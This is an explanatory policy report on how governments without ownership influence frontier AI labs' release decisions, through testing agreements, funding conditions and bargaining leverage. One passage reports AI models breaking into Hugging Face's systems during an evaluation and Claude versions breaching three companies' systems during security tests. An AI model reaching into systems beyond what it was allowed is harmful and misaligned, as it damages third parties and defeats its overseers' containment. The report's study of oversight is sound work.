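# How governments and partner states influence the release decisions of AI labs they do not own

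## What it means to influence a lab from outside

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Governments do not own these companies but have strong reasons to care what the labs release. For example, a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help an intruder find them. A government that wants a lab to delay a release, strengthen its safeguards or limit it to fewer users has to act from outside. If it has legal authority over the lab, it may order the change. Otherwise it depends on leverage, which is the ability to change a lab's decision by offering or withholding something the lab values, such as money, customers or expert knowledge.

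### What a lab decides when it releases a model

A deployment decision is a lab's choice about whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards, or whether to withdraw it. A lab makes several such decisions about one model. Its own staff usually get the model first and use it to write code or run experiments. The lab may then give it to a small group of vetted outsiders, such as companies that defend computer networks, before opening it to everybody. This is called a staged release, and a lab can stop partway through. By October 2026 Anthropic was holding back the full release of a new model that it called too dangerous for the public, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). A lab can easily withdraw a model that it runs only on its own servers by switching it off. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers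 that make up the trained system), it can no longer withdraw the model, because everyone who downloaded them keeps a working copy.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safety work by stage. During research, engineers contain the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, they monitor it closely and test its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). During external deployment, the company also protects against misuse by the public.

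OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rulebook for severe risks, shows most clearly how a lab reaches a release decision. Staff test what the model can do and compare the results with two thresholds, defined in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Some of this may change, as Constantin (2026) reported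 in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyber attacks.

No government official signs anything in this procedure. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* recounts that developers questioned by British members of parliament said they would not release unsafe models, but each company applied its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them. An outside government therefore has to work through the existing steps. It can supply a test result the lab did not have, press for a stronger safeguard, or change the gains and losses that the leadership weighs at the end.

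### Home governments and partner states

A lab's home government is the government of the country where it is based, which has legal authority over it. For most frontier labs, that country is the United States. A home government can pass new laws or issue orders under existing ones. In June 2026, for example, Washington issued an export-control order, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreigners. French and German officials want Europe to depend as little as possible on Silicon Valley. *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, attributes this partly to Washington's willingness to cut foreigners off from the most advanced models.

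Much of what the US government does still depends on the labs' agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Department of Commerce, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the companies' participation as voluntary. Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on advanced AI, continues that approach. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the order sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities and asks officials to work with industry on choosing "trusted partners" who may receive models early.

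CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matches a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The centre's earlier agreements and assessments carry the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology as one of the centre's tasks. A foreign government that tries to bind an American lab by law may therefore face opposition from the agency that tests the lab's models.

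A partner state is a friendly foreign government that uses, tests, funds or hosts a lab's systems. Britain is the best-equipped example. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and moved to the centre of government in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British figure. The partner state therefore has the larger testing body, even though it is the home government that has the power to give orders.

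Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, acknowledged in an October 2026 speech, covered in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that much of the technology that would shape Britain's economy and security was being developed outside the country. His message to labs that could not control a system's risks, "do not release the system", was a request. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that the accompanying measures contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. ITPro also noted that UK AISI had "once again" received early access to major American models, which implies that the access had lapsed.

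Partner states can also pass their own laws, and the EU has gone further than Britain in doing so. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which bind companies that sell in the EU wherever they are headquartered. Britain relies on voluntary testing, though Narayan said in August 2026 that ministers would consider legislation if it stopped working, as International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. A company can avoid a territorial law by staying out of the territory. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI pulled out of a planned data-centre campus in Britain, citing regulation and energy costs. Narayan, who disputed that either was prohibitive, had no power to make the company stay.

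The distinction between home state and partner state can blur. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so Britain has more authority over its staff and premises than over OpenAI's, but much less than the United States has over the parent.

### Four instruments

Governments that seek influence without ownership use four main instruments, often several at a time.

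A *funding condition* is a term in a contract, grant or investment that restricts what the recipient may do or requires it to do something. For example, Britain's state-backed Sovereign AI Fund, which has invested in the new model developer Ineffable Intelligence, could invest in a developer only if the developer promises to submit its models for testing.

Under an *access agreement*, a lab lets a government body examine a model, often before release. In May 2026, CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

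A *consultation right* entitles a government to be told about a decision and to give its views before it is made, but not to block it. The United States gave Britain assurances of this kind about nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

A *treaty-conformity requirement* makes supply, market access or investment depend on whether conduct or products meet the terms of a treaty. No treaty yet governs the release of frontier models, so the closest working example comes from foreign law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and with a Californian statute (OpenAI, 2026).

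A lab may accept several of these arrangements at once and find little conflict between them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists CAISI testing, the EU code and the partnership with UK AISI as building blocks of a safety regime that American companies have already adopted.

### A ladder of rights

An instrument's strength depends on the right it gives the government, not on what the instrument is called. A funding condition, for example, may require a lab to send the government an annual letter, or it may forbid the lab to release a model without permission. These rights can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

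| Right | What the government may do | What the lab still decides |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Learn of a planned release, a test result or an incident | What, if anything, to do about it |
| To test | Examine the model itself | Whether to act on the findings |
| To be heard | State its view before the decision | The decision, after listening |
| To delay | Hold up the release for a set time or until the lab meets a condition | Whether to release once the delay ends |
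| To veto | Block the release by withholding agreement | Whether to try again with a changed model |

UK AISI and CAISI are on the second rung, and only because labs allow it. Neither uses its tests to license systems. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, stressed early on that UK AISI did not intend its evaluations to label a system safe or unsafe. UK AISI describes its close work with companies as a way to support their "safety-related decisions", which suggests it is being heard, but a lab that listens out of courtesy or self-interest can stop. The House of Commons committee has proposed going much further, with a statutory regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

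A government's formal rights are an imperfect guide to its influence. A lab's home government may have no formal right to delay a model but still get a delay by asking, because the lab knows that an order could follow. A partner state may have a written right to test models without ever changing a release date.

### Why governments attach conditions early

Most of these arrangements apply to research, testing or funding, months before the release the government cares about. One reason is that some releases are final. The Commons committee heard that companies cannot reliably recall certain models after people have copied and distributed them widely. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. CAISI published its assessment after the release, when the assessment could still inform users but could not keep the model from them.

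Harm can also begin before any release. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident, together with preliminary evidence about Astra, as grounds for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Anthropic disclosed that versions of its Claude models had breached three companies' systems during security tests. Government conditions that applied only to public release would not have covered any of these incidents.

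Ignorance also limits a government's influence, because a minister who does not know what a model can do cannot ask for a particular safeguard. The British government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments would regulate well only if they understood the technology better, and that only governments could run tests that draw on sensitive national-security knowledge. Early access to models is a good way to gain that understanding. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying system can do. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that companies had not yet released.

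Timing also affects how much a lab gives up by making a concession. A lab that has not announced a launch date can easily add a test or a safeguard, but once customers are waiting, the same change means losing revenue and face. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient as labs come to have more to lose from transparency. If that is right, a government does better to secure its terms while labs can still easily grant them.

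Early conditions, however, can leave a government with no influence over the release itself. A lab's promise to hand over a model for testing doesn't commit it to any particular response to the results, and the government may have used up its leverage to get access.

### Why influence is hard to prove

On Saturday 28 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Two days later, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The call did not necessarily cause the delay, since Anthropic may have already decided on it. The Associated Press reported both events and drew no connection between them. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham pressed Amodei on what Anthropic was seeing in its research, how much the pace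 of progress worried him and what governments should do, which falls short of asking for a six-week delay.

To say that a government influenced a lab is to say that the lab would otherwise have decided differently, and nobody can observe what it would have decided. This is especially hard to judge with frontier labs because their own rules already call for tests, safeguards and sometimes delays. A lab that fixes a fault after a government test might have found the fault itself a week later. Labs that sign access agreements may be the ones that already meant to test thoroughly, in which case the agreement explains little of their later good conduct. The parties' own accounts are limited evidence, since a testing agency needs results to justify its budget and a company would rather seem responsible than obedient. NIST writes that its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", which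 allows both the agency and the labs to take credit.

Influence can also be invisible. A lab that expects a government to object may drop a plan before any official hears of it, and the record will then show no intervention.

A claim of influence is more believable when the lab announced a plan and then changed it, or when the government's testers found something the lab's own staff had missed. It is most believable when the lab resisted in public and then gave way, because a company seldom fights a measure it was about to take.

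Different sources can supply different parts of the answer. Bargaining theory can show when a condition ought to work, but not whether it did. Agreements and test records show what a lab promised and which faults it fixed. The American and British cases of 2026 provide dates and sequences, but the cases are few and the participants have said little about their motives. Disputes over contracts and grants are useful when a company refuses a term, because the refusal shows what the money was worth to it. Government archives on nuclear consultation record what officials said in private about an ally's objections. No lab has yet disclosed comparable records, but the archives concern states and weapons. Laws in force show what companies must do and whether they comply, but not how much they would have done anyway. Statistical studies come closest to measuring the missing comparison, because they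 compare many cases with a condition to many without one. There are too few frontier labs for such a sample, so the estimates have to come from other fields.

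## When a condition can change a lab's decision: bargaining theory

A government's condition sets a lab back, for example by delaying a launch or making a product less capable. The lab will accept this only if refusing would leave it worse off. How much worse depends on its outside option, the best alternative it has if the two sides reach no agreement. Economists and political scientists have developed this reasoning mainly to study how powerful states put economic pressure on other states and on foreign companies. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes such pressure, like war, as a bargaining problem in which power depends on the outside option. The same logic applies to a ministry that wants something from an AI company.

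### The lab's choice

Suppose an outside government supplies something a lab values at *s*, perhaps a contract, a grant or help from expert testers. In return, it asks for a concession that costs the lab *c*, such as delaying a release until the testers have finished. If the lab agrees, it ends up with *s* − *c*.

If the lab refuses, the government may or may not carry out its threat. With probability *p* it withdraws its support, and the lab falls back on the best substitute, worth *a*. Otherwise the government backs down and the lab keeps *s* without conceding anything. On average, then, refusal is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*s*. The lab accepts if *s* − *c* is at least as large as that, which simplifies to:

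*c* ≤ *p*(*s* − *a*)

The right-hand side is the most the lab will give up to keep the government's support. It depends on the gap between *s* and *a*, so even a large contract gives the government little leverage if another customer would pay nearly as much.

The lab's decision can depend on how good a substitute it can find for the government's support. Suppose the lab would lose 40 by making the concession, the government's support is worth 200 to it, and the chance of withdrawal if it refuses is 0.8. If the best substitute is worth 170, the lab's expected loss from refusing is 0.8 × (200 − 170) = 24, which is less than 40, so it refuses. If the best substitute is worth only 100, the expected loss is 0.8 × (200 − 100) = 80, so it accepts. The decision switches when the substitute is worth 150. With a substitute worth 170, the government can't change the decision by making withdrawal more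 likely, because the lab would lose only 30 even if withdrawal were certain.

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) build a much larger model on the same foundation. Their "hegemon" is a country that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships. Its targets choose to comply when the threatened loss is greater than the cost of meeting the demand. They define the hegemon's power over a target as the largest private cost it can get the target to bear. They find that the most useful inputs to threaten to cut off are widely used, add a lot of value and have poor substitutes. Oil and rare earths have these traits for physical reasons, while payment systems have them because everybody gains from using the same one.

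A government that supplies several things can also threaten to withdraw them together. Suppose a lab would lose 30 if it had to replace the government's testers, 40 if it had to replace the government's contracts, and 40 if it made the concession the government wants. At *p* = 0.8 the threats are worth 24 and 32, so neither would succeed alone, but a joint threat is worth 56 and would succeed. Clayton and colleagues give the example of a country that cuts a target off from both dollar finance and semiconductors. A partner state whose testing body, health service and investment fund negotiate separately with a lab gives up this advantage.

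Even a lab that depends heavily on a government may have no reason to grant it a political concession. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) showed that one-sided dependence does not by itself produce political influence, since the less dependent side could use its strength to get a better price instead. That side gains from asking for a political concession only if trading money for the concession leaves both sides better off than bargaining over money alone. In the example, the lab would rather grant a concession costing 40 than a discount of 60, and the government should prefer the concession only if it is worth more than 60 to the government. Once a procurement office has driven the price down to the lab's walk-away point, it has used up the leverage, because *s* is then no larger than *a*.

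### When the home government objects

A lab that complies with a partner state may anger its home government. This could have happened in 2026, when Washington asked labs to hold models back from UK AISI. Let *q* be the chance that the home government punishes the lab for complying and *h* the size of the penalty. The lab now accepts only if *c* + *qh* ≤ *p*(*s* − *a*).

The lab accepted when it had a substitute worth 100. If complying also carries a 0.2 chance of a penalty of 500, the expected penalty is 100. The lab's expected loss from complying then rises from 40 to 140, so it refuses again.

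| Invented case | Cost of complying | Most the lab will give up | Lab's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitute (*a* = 170) | 40 | 24 | Refuses |
| Poor substitute (*a* = 100) | 40 | 80 | Accepts |
| Poor substitute, and the home government may punish compliance | 140 | 80 | Refuses |

With these numbers, the lab will refuse if the chance of a penalty is above 8 per cent. A home government with broad powers over licences, exports and contracts can therefore block a partner state's condition just by hinting at a penalty.

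But the home government doesn't always win. Clayton and colleagues note that powerful countries often pressure foreign firms into actions their own governments oppose. Foreign banks, for example, give up business that is legal at home when American sanctions threaten their business with the United States. In these cases the outsider controls something the bank can hardly replace. The lab in the example would defy its home government only if its best substitute were worth 25 or less.

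Instead of pressing the lab directly, a partner state could press the lab's home government to impose the condition. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compares the two routes. Its example is an American effort to keep advanced chip-making machines out of China, which could target either the Dutch manufacturer ASML or the Dutch government. A government is harder to persuade because it considers costs to its whole economy that a single firm ignores. Once persuaded, though, it can direct firms over which the outside state has no leverage. For a partner state facing American labs, pressing the home government would require enough leverage over Washington, which few countries have.

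In the working paper, the economists assume that the target's government stays passive while a foreign power coerces its firms, which they acknowledge is "not innocuous". The assumption fits frontier labs poorly, because their home government has its own plans for who should get the models.

### Credible threats

The probability *p* is the lab's estimate, and the lab will consider how much withdrawal would hurt the government. A health service that has built its records system around one lab's model can't cancel the contract without disrupting its hospitals, and the lab will discount the threat because it knows this.

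Withholding testing is an especially weak threat. A testing institute that stops examining a lab's models to punish the lab loses its own view of them, which was the reason for the agreement. The lab loses some useful advice, but unless it values that advice highly, the institute is hurt more.

A government may still carry out a threat that would hurt it too, so that other labs will believe the next one. Clayton and colleagues assume this firmness in their model, where suppliers permanently refuse to deal with a firm once it has cheated them in certain ways. Real governments find it hard to be that consistent, because ministers change and a department that needs a product will usually resume buying it.

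Other governments also affect the calculation. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, lists the conditions under which ordinary economic sanctions tend to work: the demand is clear, several countries cooperate, no outside supporter helps the target, and neither side expects much future conflict. Cooperation and the lack of outside help both keep *a* low. Expected conflict raises *c*, since a target that thinks one concession will lead to further demands has more to lose by conceding. A single European government that threatens to drop a lab therefore has less leverage if its neighbours are offering the lab sites and customers.

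### Timing

Only future support counts towards *s*. Suppose that a government promises a grant of 200 in four equal instalments and the lab has no substitute for it. Before the first payment, with *p* still at 0.8, the lab would accept a condition costing up to 160. When only the last instalment of 50 remains, it would accept one costing up to 40. Once the government has paid the full amount, it has no leverage left from the grant. A contract can give the government a right to recover the money, but then the leverage comes from the courts and the repayment clause.

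Fixed investment can shift bargaining power towards the government. In 1971 the American economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, with mining and oil companies in developing countries in mind. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, so the host offers low taxes to attract it. Once the company has sunk a mine, it can't move it, and the host raises the taxes. In the invented example, a lab choosing a site for a data centre might have an alternative worth 170, which falls to 100 after it has built. The lab will then accept a condition it would have refused at the start. OpenAI dropped its planned British campus at the early stage, when a company loses little by leaving.

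Economists call it the hold-up problem when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other then demands better terms. A lab that expects this will build less, spread its data centres over several countries or insist on a long contract that fixes the rules in advance. A government that plans to add release conditions later may therefore not get the data centre it meant to attach them to. Governments face the same problem, because a ministry that rebuilds its services around one lab's product gives that lab more bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

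### What the government can see

Besides complying or refusing openly, the lab can agree and then secretly break its promise. If the government has a chance *d* of discovering the breach, honest compliance is worthwhile only if *c* ≤ *dp*(*s* − *a*). With the poor substitute, *p*(*s* − *a*) was 80, so a concession costing 40 requires at least a 0.5 chance of discovery. At a chance of 0.4, *dp*(*s* − *a*) is only 32, so the lab does better by agreeing and cheating.

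Anyone can see whether a model has gone on sale, but a government will find it much harder to tell whether a lab's engineers are using a model the lab promised to restrict, or whether the lab has loosened a filter since the test. To check compliance with conditions on internal use or filters, the government needs inspection rights, logs or staff willing to report a breach.

### Rival labs

The cost of a condition depends partly on what competitors do. A six-week delay may cost a lab 40 if every leading lab accepts it, but 90 if rivals use the time to win its customers. If the right-hand side is 80, the lab would accept the delay under an industry-wide rule but refuse it if it were the only lab asked. A government therefore has reason to make the same demand of all the labs at once, and a lab that has already accepted a costly condition has reason to ask for a law that binds the others.

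Competition can also make a condition spread. In the working paper on the targets of coercion, Clayton and colleagues consider an American campaign to make European firms drop equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The equipment is more useful when more firms use it, so each firm that drops it makes it less attractive to the rest. This worsens their outside options and lets Washington demand more of them. No firm takes this effect into account when it gives in.

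Whether AI labs would do the same depends on the condition. If most labs submit to government testing and customers come to expect it, a lab that refuses looks suspect and its outside option gets worse. If most labs agree to a delay, the outside option of a lab that refuses improves, because each lab that waits leaves it more business. Testing should therefore spread through voluntary agreements more easily than delay.

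### When a right to be heard matters

The value of a consultation right comes from information. The right seems worthless in the model so far because it gives the government nothing to withhold. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The paper is about companies, where a chief executive may have the right to overrule a division manager but know so little about the division that she approves whatever he proposes. The manager then has real authority without formal authority.

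In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. Suppose the agent has the right to decide. If he knows the payoffs, he picks his favourite project. If only the principal knows them, she recommends her favourite and he adopts it, because it is better for him than doing nothing. The principal therefore decides with probability (1 − *e*)*E*, even though she has no formal power.

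In this case the lab is the agent and a government's testers are the principal. On an ordinary software fault, the lab might know what to do 90 per cent of the time and the testers 50 per cent. The testers' view then decides the outcome only when they know what to do and the lab does not, which is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, of cases. On a question about weapons that calls for classified knowledge, the lab might know 50 per cent of the time and the testers 80 per cent, so the testers' share rises to 40 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that a right to be heard is worth more on questions where the lab is often unsure and the testers usually know the answer.

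This works only if the two sides' goals partly overlap. Aghion and Tirole measure the overlap with "congruence" parameters, which give the share of its best possible result that each side gets when the other's favourite project is chosen. A lab that fears a catastrophe as much as the government does will act on a warning about one. If the government only wants its own companies to get a model first, the lab already understands the request and may have no reason to grant it.

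A formal veto can give its holder little control. A principal who has the right to decide but learns the payoffs only one time in five will approve any choice the agent proposes the other four times. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both make this worse. A principal with many subordinates has less time for each, and when a product will soon be out of date, waiting to investigate uses up much of its useful life. Both problems are familiar in AI. Labs replace their models within months, and a licensing office with few specialists could end up approving what the labs send it.

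A government's formal power over a lab may also make the lab less open. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who cannot be overruled always gains when the principal is better informed, so he shares what he knows. An agent who can be overruled may keep quiet for fear that an informed principal will reject his plan, especially if their aims differ. Aghion and Tirole doubt that the first result would hold in every extension of the model, and they cite Michael Riordan's argument that information lets a principal capture the value of investments the agent has made. A lab that hands over an unreleased AI model might similarly fear that the government will use what it learns to restrict sales or help a competitor. Still, the economic model gives a reason why labs might show more to an adviser than to a regulator, and why a testing body might learn less after gaining a veto.

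### Control over chokepoints

Some governments have leverage because of where a network runs. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks of finance and information tend to concentrate around a few hubs. New users join the network that already has the most users, which makes it even harder to leave. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

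A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. This power differs from that of a large market, or of a sole supplier over one customer, because it affects everyone who needs the network, including foreigners who do no business on the state's territory.

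The state needs both physical or legal control over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States needs European agreement to exploit it fully. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could gather information from the internet by itself but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from it.

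On this argument, the home government has the advantage in frontier AI. If hospitals, banks and security agencies around the world come to depend on a few American models, the labs become hubs under Washington's authority. Partner states are mostly users of the network. The labs give UK AISI early access voluntarily and can withdraw it, so this access is not a panopticon.

A partner state may control a different hub. Farrell observes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States has to reckon with other powers that have chokepoints of their own. The Dutch government's authority over ASML may be one. But ASML's machines go to chip-makers, who supply many industries besides AI. Withholding the machines over a single model's release would hurt so many others that a lab could reasonably doubt the threat.

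The theory has drawn criticism, including from sympathetic scholars. Drezner accepts that weaponized interdependence is real but warns that analysts have stretched the term to cover almost any economic pressure. He points out that Russia got uneven results from its control of gas pipelines, and that China weakened its own long-run position when it withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010. Targets look for ways around a hub, and they find them most easily where technology changes fast. He concludes that controlling a hub makes a state more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee success. A state's influence therefore cannot be inferred from its position in the network alone.

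An essay from the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls the security fears about interdependence "greatly exaggerated". It argues that trade ties still restrain governments, including China's, and that policies based on fear of dependence could cause the conflict they are meant to prevent.

For AI, the criticism about work-arounds seems the strongest. A government that cuts foreigners off from the best closed models gives them a reason to adopt open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off. Whether they can do so without losing much depends on how far behind the open models are, and that gap is another value of *a*.

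### What the model leaves out

The model treats a lab as a single calculating actor in a one-off negotiation, but a real lab will negotiate with the same officials again and cares what customers, courts and voters think of it. It may accept a condition that fails the test above because a public refusal would make it look reckless, or refuse one that passes to avoid a reputation for giving way. Reputation can be included in *c* or *s*, but nobody has a good way to measure it, so the model could be adjusted to fit any decision and would then explain very little.

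Shared beliefs about risk are a bigger problem for anyone trying to detect influence. If a lab's leaders think a model is dangerous, a delay may leave them no worse off on balance, so *c* is zero or negative. The lab then agrees to the delay regardless of what the government offers. A test result can also influence the lab by persuasion, changing what its leaders believe and so lowering *c* without any threat or reward.

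This account also leaves out staff. Researchers with rare skills can threaten to leave, and a lab may fear losing them more than losing a government contract. They can press the lab to accept a safety condition or to refuse a military one.

Finally, the example assumed that both sides knew the numbers. In practice a government has to guess how much a lab's substitutes are worth, and the lab has an interest in exaggerating their value. Bad guesses are one reason threats fail and governments have to carry them out.

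### Predictions the evidence can test

The theory is useful here only if it could turn out to be wrong. Several of its predictions can be checked against what labs and governments have done:

- Labs accept costly conditions more often when they can't easily replace what the government supplies. A lab with another buyer or investor ready should refuse the same term.
- Conditions tied to future payments or continuing access hold better than conditions tied to money already paid.
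- When a home government and a partner state want opposite things, the lab follows its home government, except where the partner controls something nearly irreplaceable.
- Labs keep promises about launch dates and customer lists more reliably than promises about internal use.
- Labs agree to testing one at a time, but resist long delays unless their rivals must wait too.
- A right to be heard changes decisions mainly where officials know something the lab does not. On commercial questions it should change very little.

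If a lab repeatedly accepted burdensome conditions from a government that had nothing to withhold, that would be evidence against the bargaining account. Reputation, persuasion or pressure from staff would then better explain the lab's decisions.

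## Access agreements: what they promise and what testing has changed

Labs have accepted government testing one at a time, as bargaining theory predicts for a condition that requires little of them and looks bad to refuse. By May 2026 the five leading American developers had agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, and Britain had signed memoranda with three of them. Government testers have found faults, and the labs have fixed them. As far as the public record shows, though, the labs based their larger decisions (to narrow a release, pause work on a model or drop it) on their own tests.

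### The American agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement only summarises the memoranda, and does not define a major model or specify how long before release the institute would receive one.

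On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of their own. CAISI also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had presented the centre's change of name in 2025 as a move away from regulation imposed "under the guise of national security", but the centre's work stayed largely the same, and it went on testing models for the same cyber, biological and chemical risks. Anthropic renegotiated while it was still in litigation with the federal government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon, so it must either find the testing useful or see little harm in allowing it.

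The 2026 agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST says that staff from several agencies may take part and that they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, whose results the public may never see. NIST's announcement includes no rule on who may publish findings, no end date and no procedure for leaving. Congress has not given CAISI a permanent basis in law, so a new administration could probably close it or change its task without a vote.

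### The British memoranda

Britain published the text of its memoranda. In February 2025, Anthropic and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed to continue a research collaboration, through UK AISI, on what AI systems can do and how to reduce the risks. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) contains no promise to hand over a model. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which followed in July, commits OpenAI to even less. The two sides agreed to work together to understand capabilities and risks, work that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

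Google DeepMind went furthest, giving UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The memorandum runs for 36 months, but it does not define "priority" or require access before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads the London-based lab, signed it, but the contracting party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a second memorandum, made with UK AISI itself. It covers research more than testing, and provides for joint publications and the sharing of proprietary models and data.

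All three government memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so a lab can end the arrangement by no longer cooperating. None has a clause on who may publish test results, how a party may leave or what happens if a lab refuses access.

Britain also asked for little in the memoranda in exchange for other things the labs wanted. Testing takes up a paragraph or so in each. The rest concerns public services, scientific research and investment, including a possible version of Google's Gemini model for government departments and a possible role for OpenAI in Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. Britain could have gained leverage by making that business depend on access, but it ruled this out with Google by agreeing that taking part in the memorandum would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for contracts. The clause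 has a good purpose, which is to protect fair procurement, but it also means that officials can't use one department's contracts to support another's request for a model.

Testers have received much more than these texts promise. In May 2025, OpenAI was already giving UK AISI versions of its models with some safeguards removed, two months before it signed a memorandum that did not mention such versions. Anthropic refers to separate agreements with the two testing bodies. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI, covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

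| Agreement | What the government may see, and when | Who may publish, and how it ends | Highest right it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Not covered in the announcement | To test |
| US with five labs, 2026 | Models before and after release, in classified settings if needed | Not covered in the announcement | To test |
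| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Shared research on capabilities and risks; no timing | No clause on either | To be told |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Whatever information the two sides choose to exchange; no timing | No clause on either | To be told, if OpenAI agrees |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Frontier models, with "priority" but no stated timing | No clause on publishing test results; lapses after 36 months | To test |

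No agreement in the table gives a government the right to delay or veto a release. The American memoranda of 2024 come closest to a right to be heard, because the institute planned to give the companies feedback, but neither company had to wait for it before releasing a model.

### How a pre-release test runs

A lab first decides which versions of the model to hand over. Versions without safeguards reveal the model's full abilities, while the version customers will use shows how well the safeguards hold. In 2025 Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected (Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). It also gave testers documents on the design of its safeguards and a list of known weaknesses, so that they could focus on where problems were likely.

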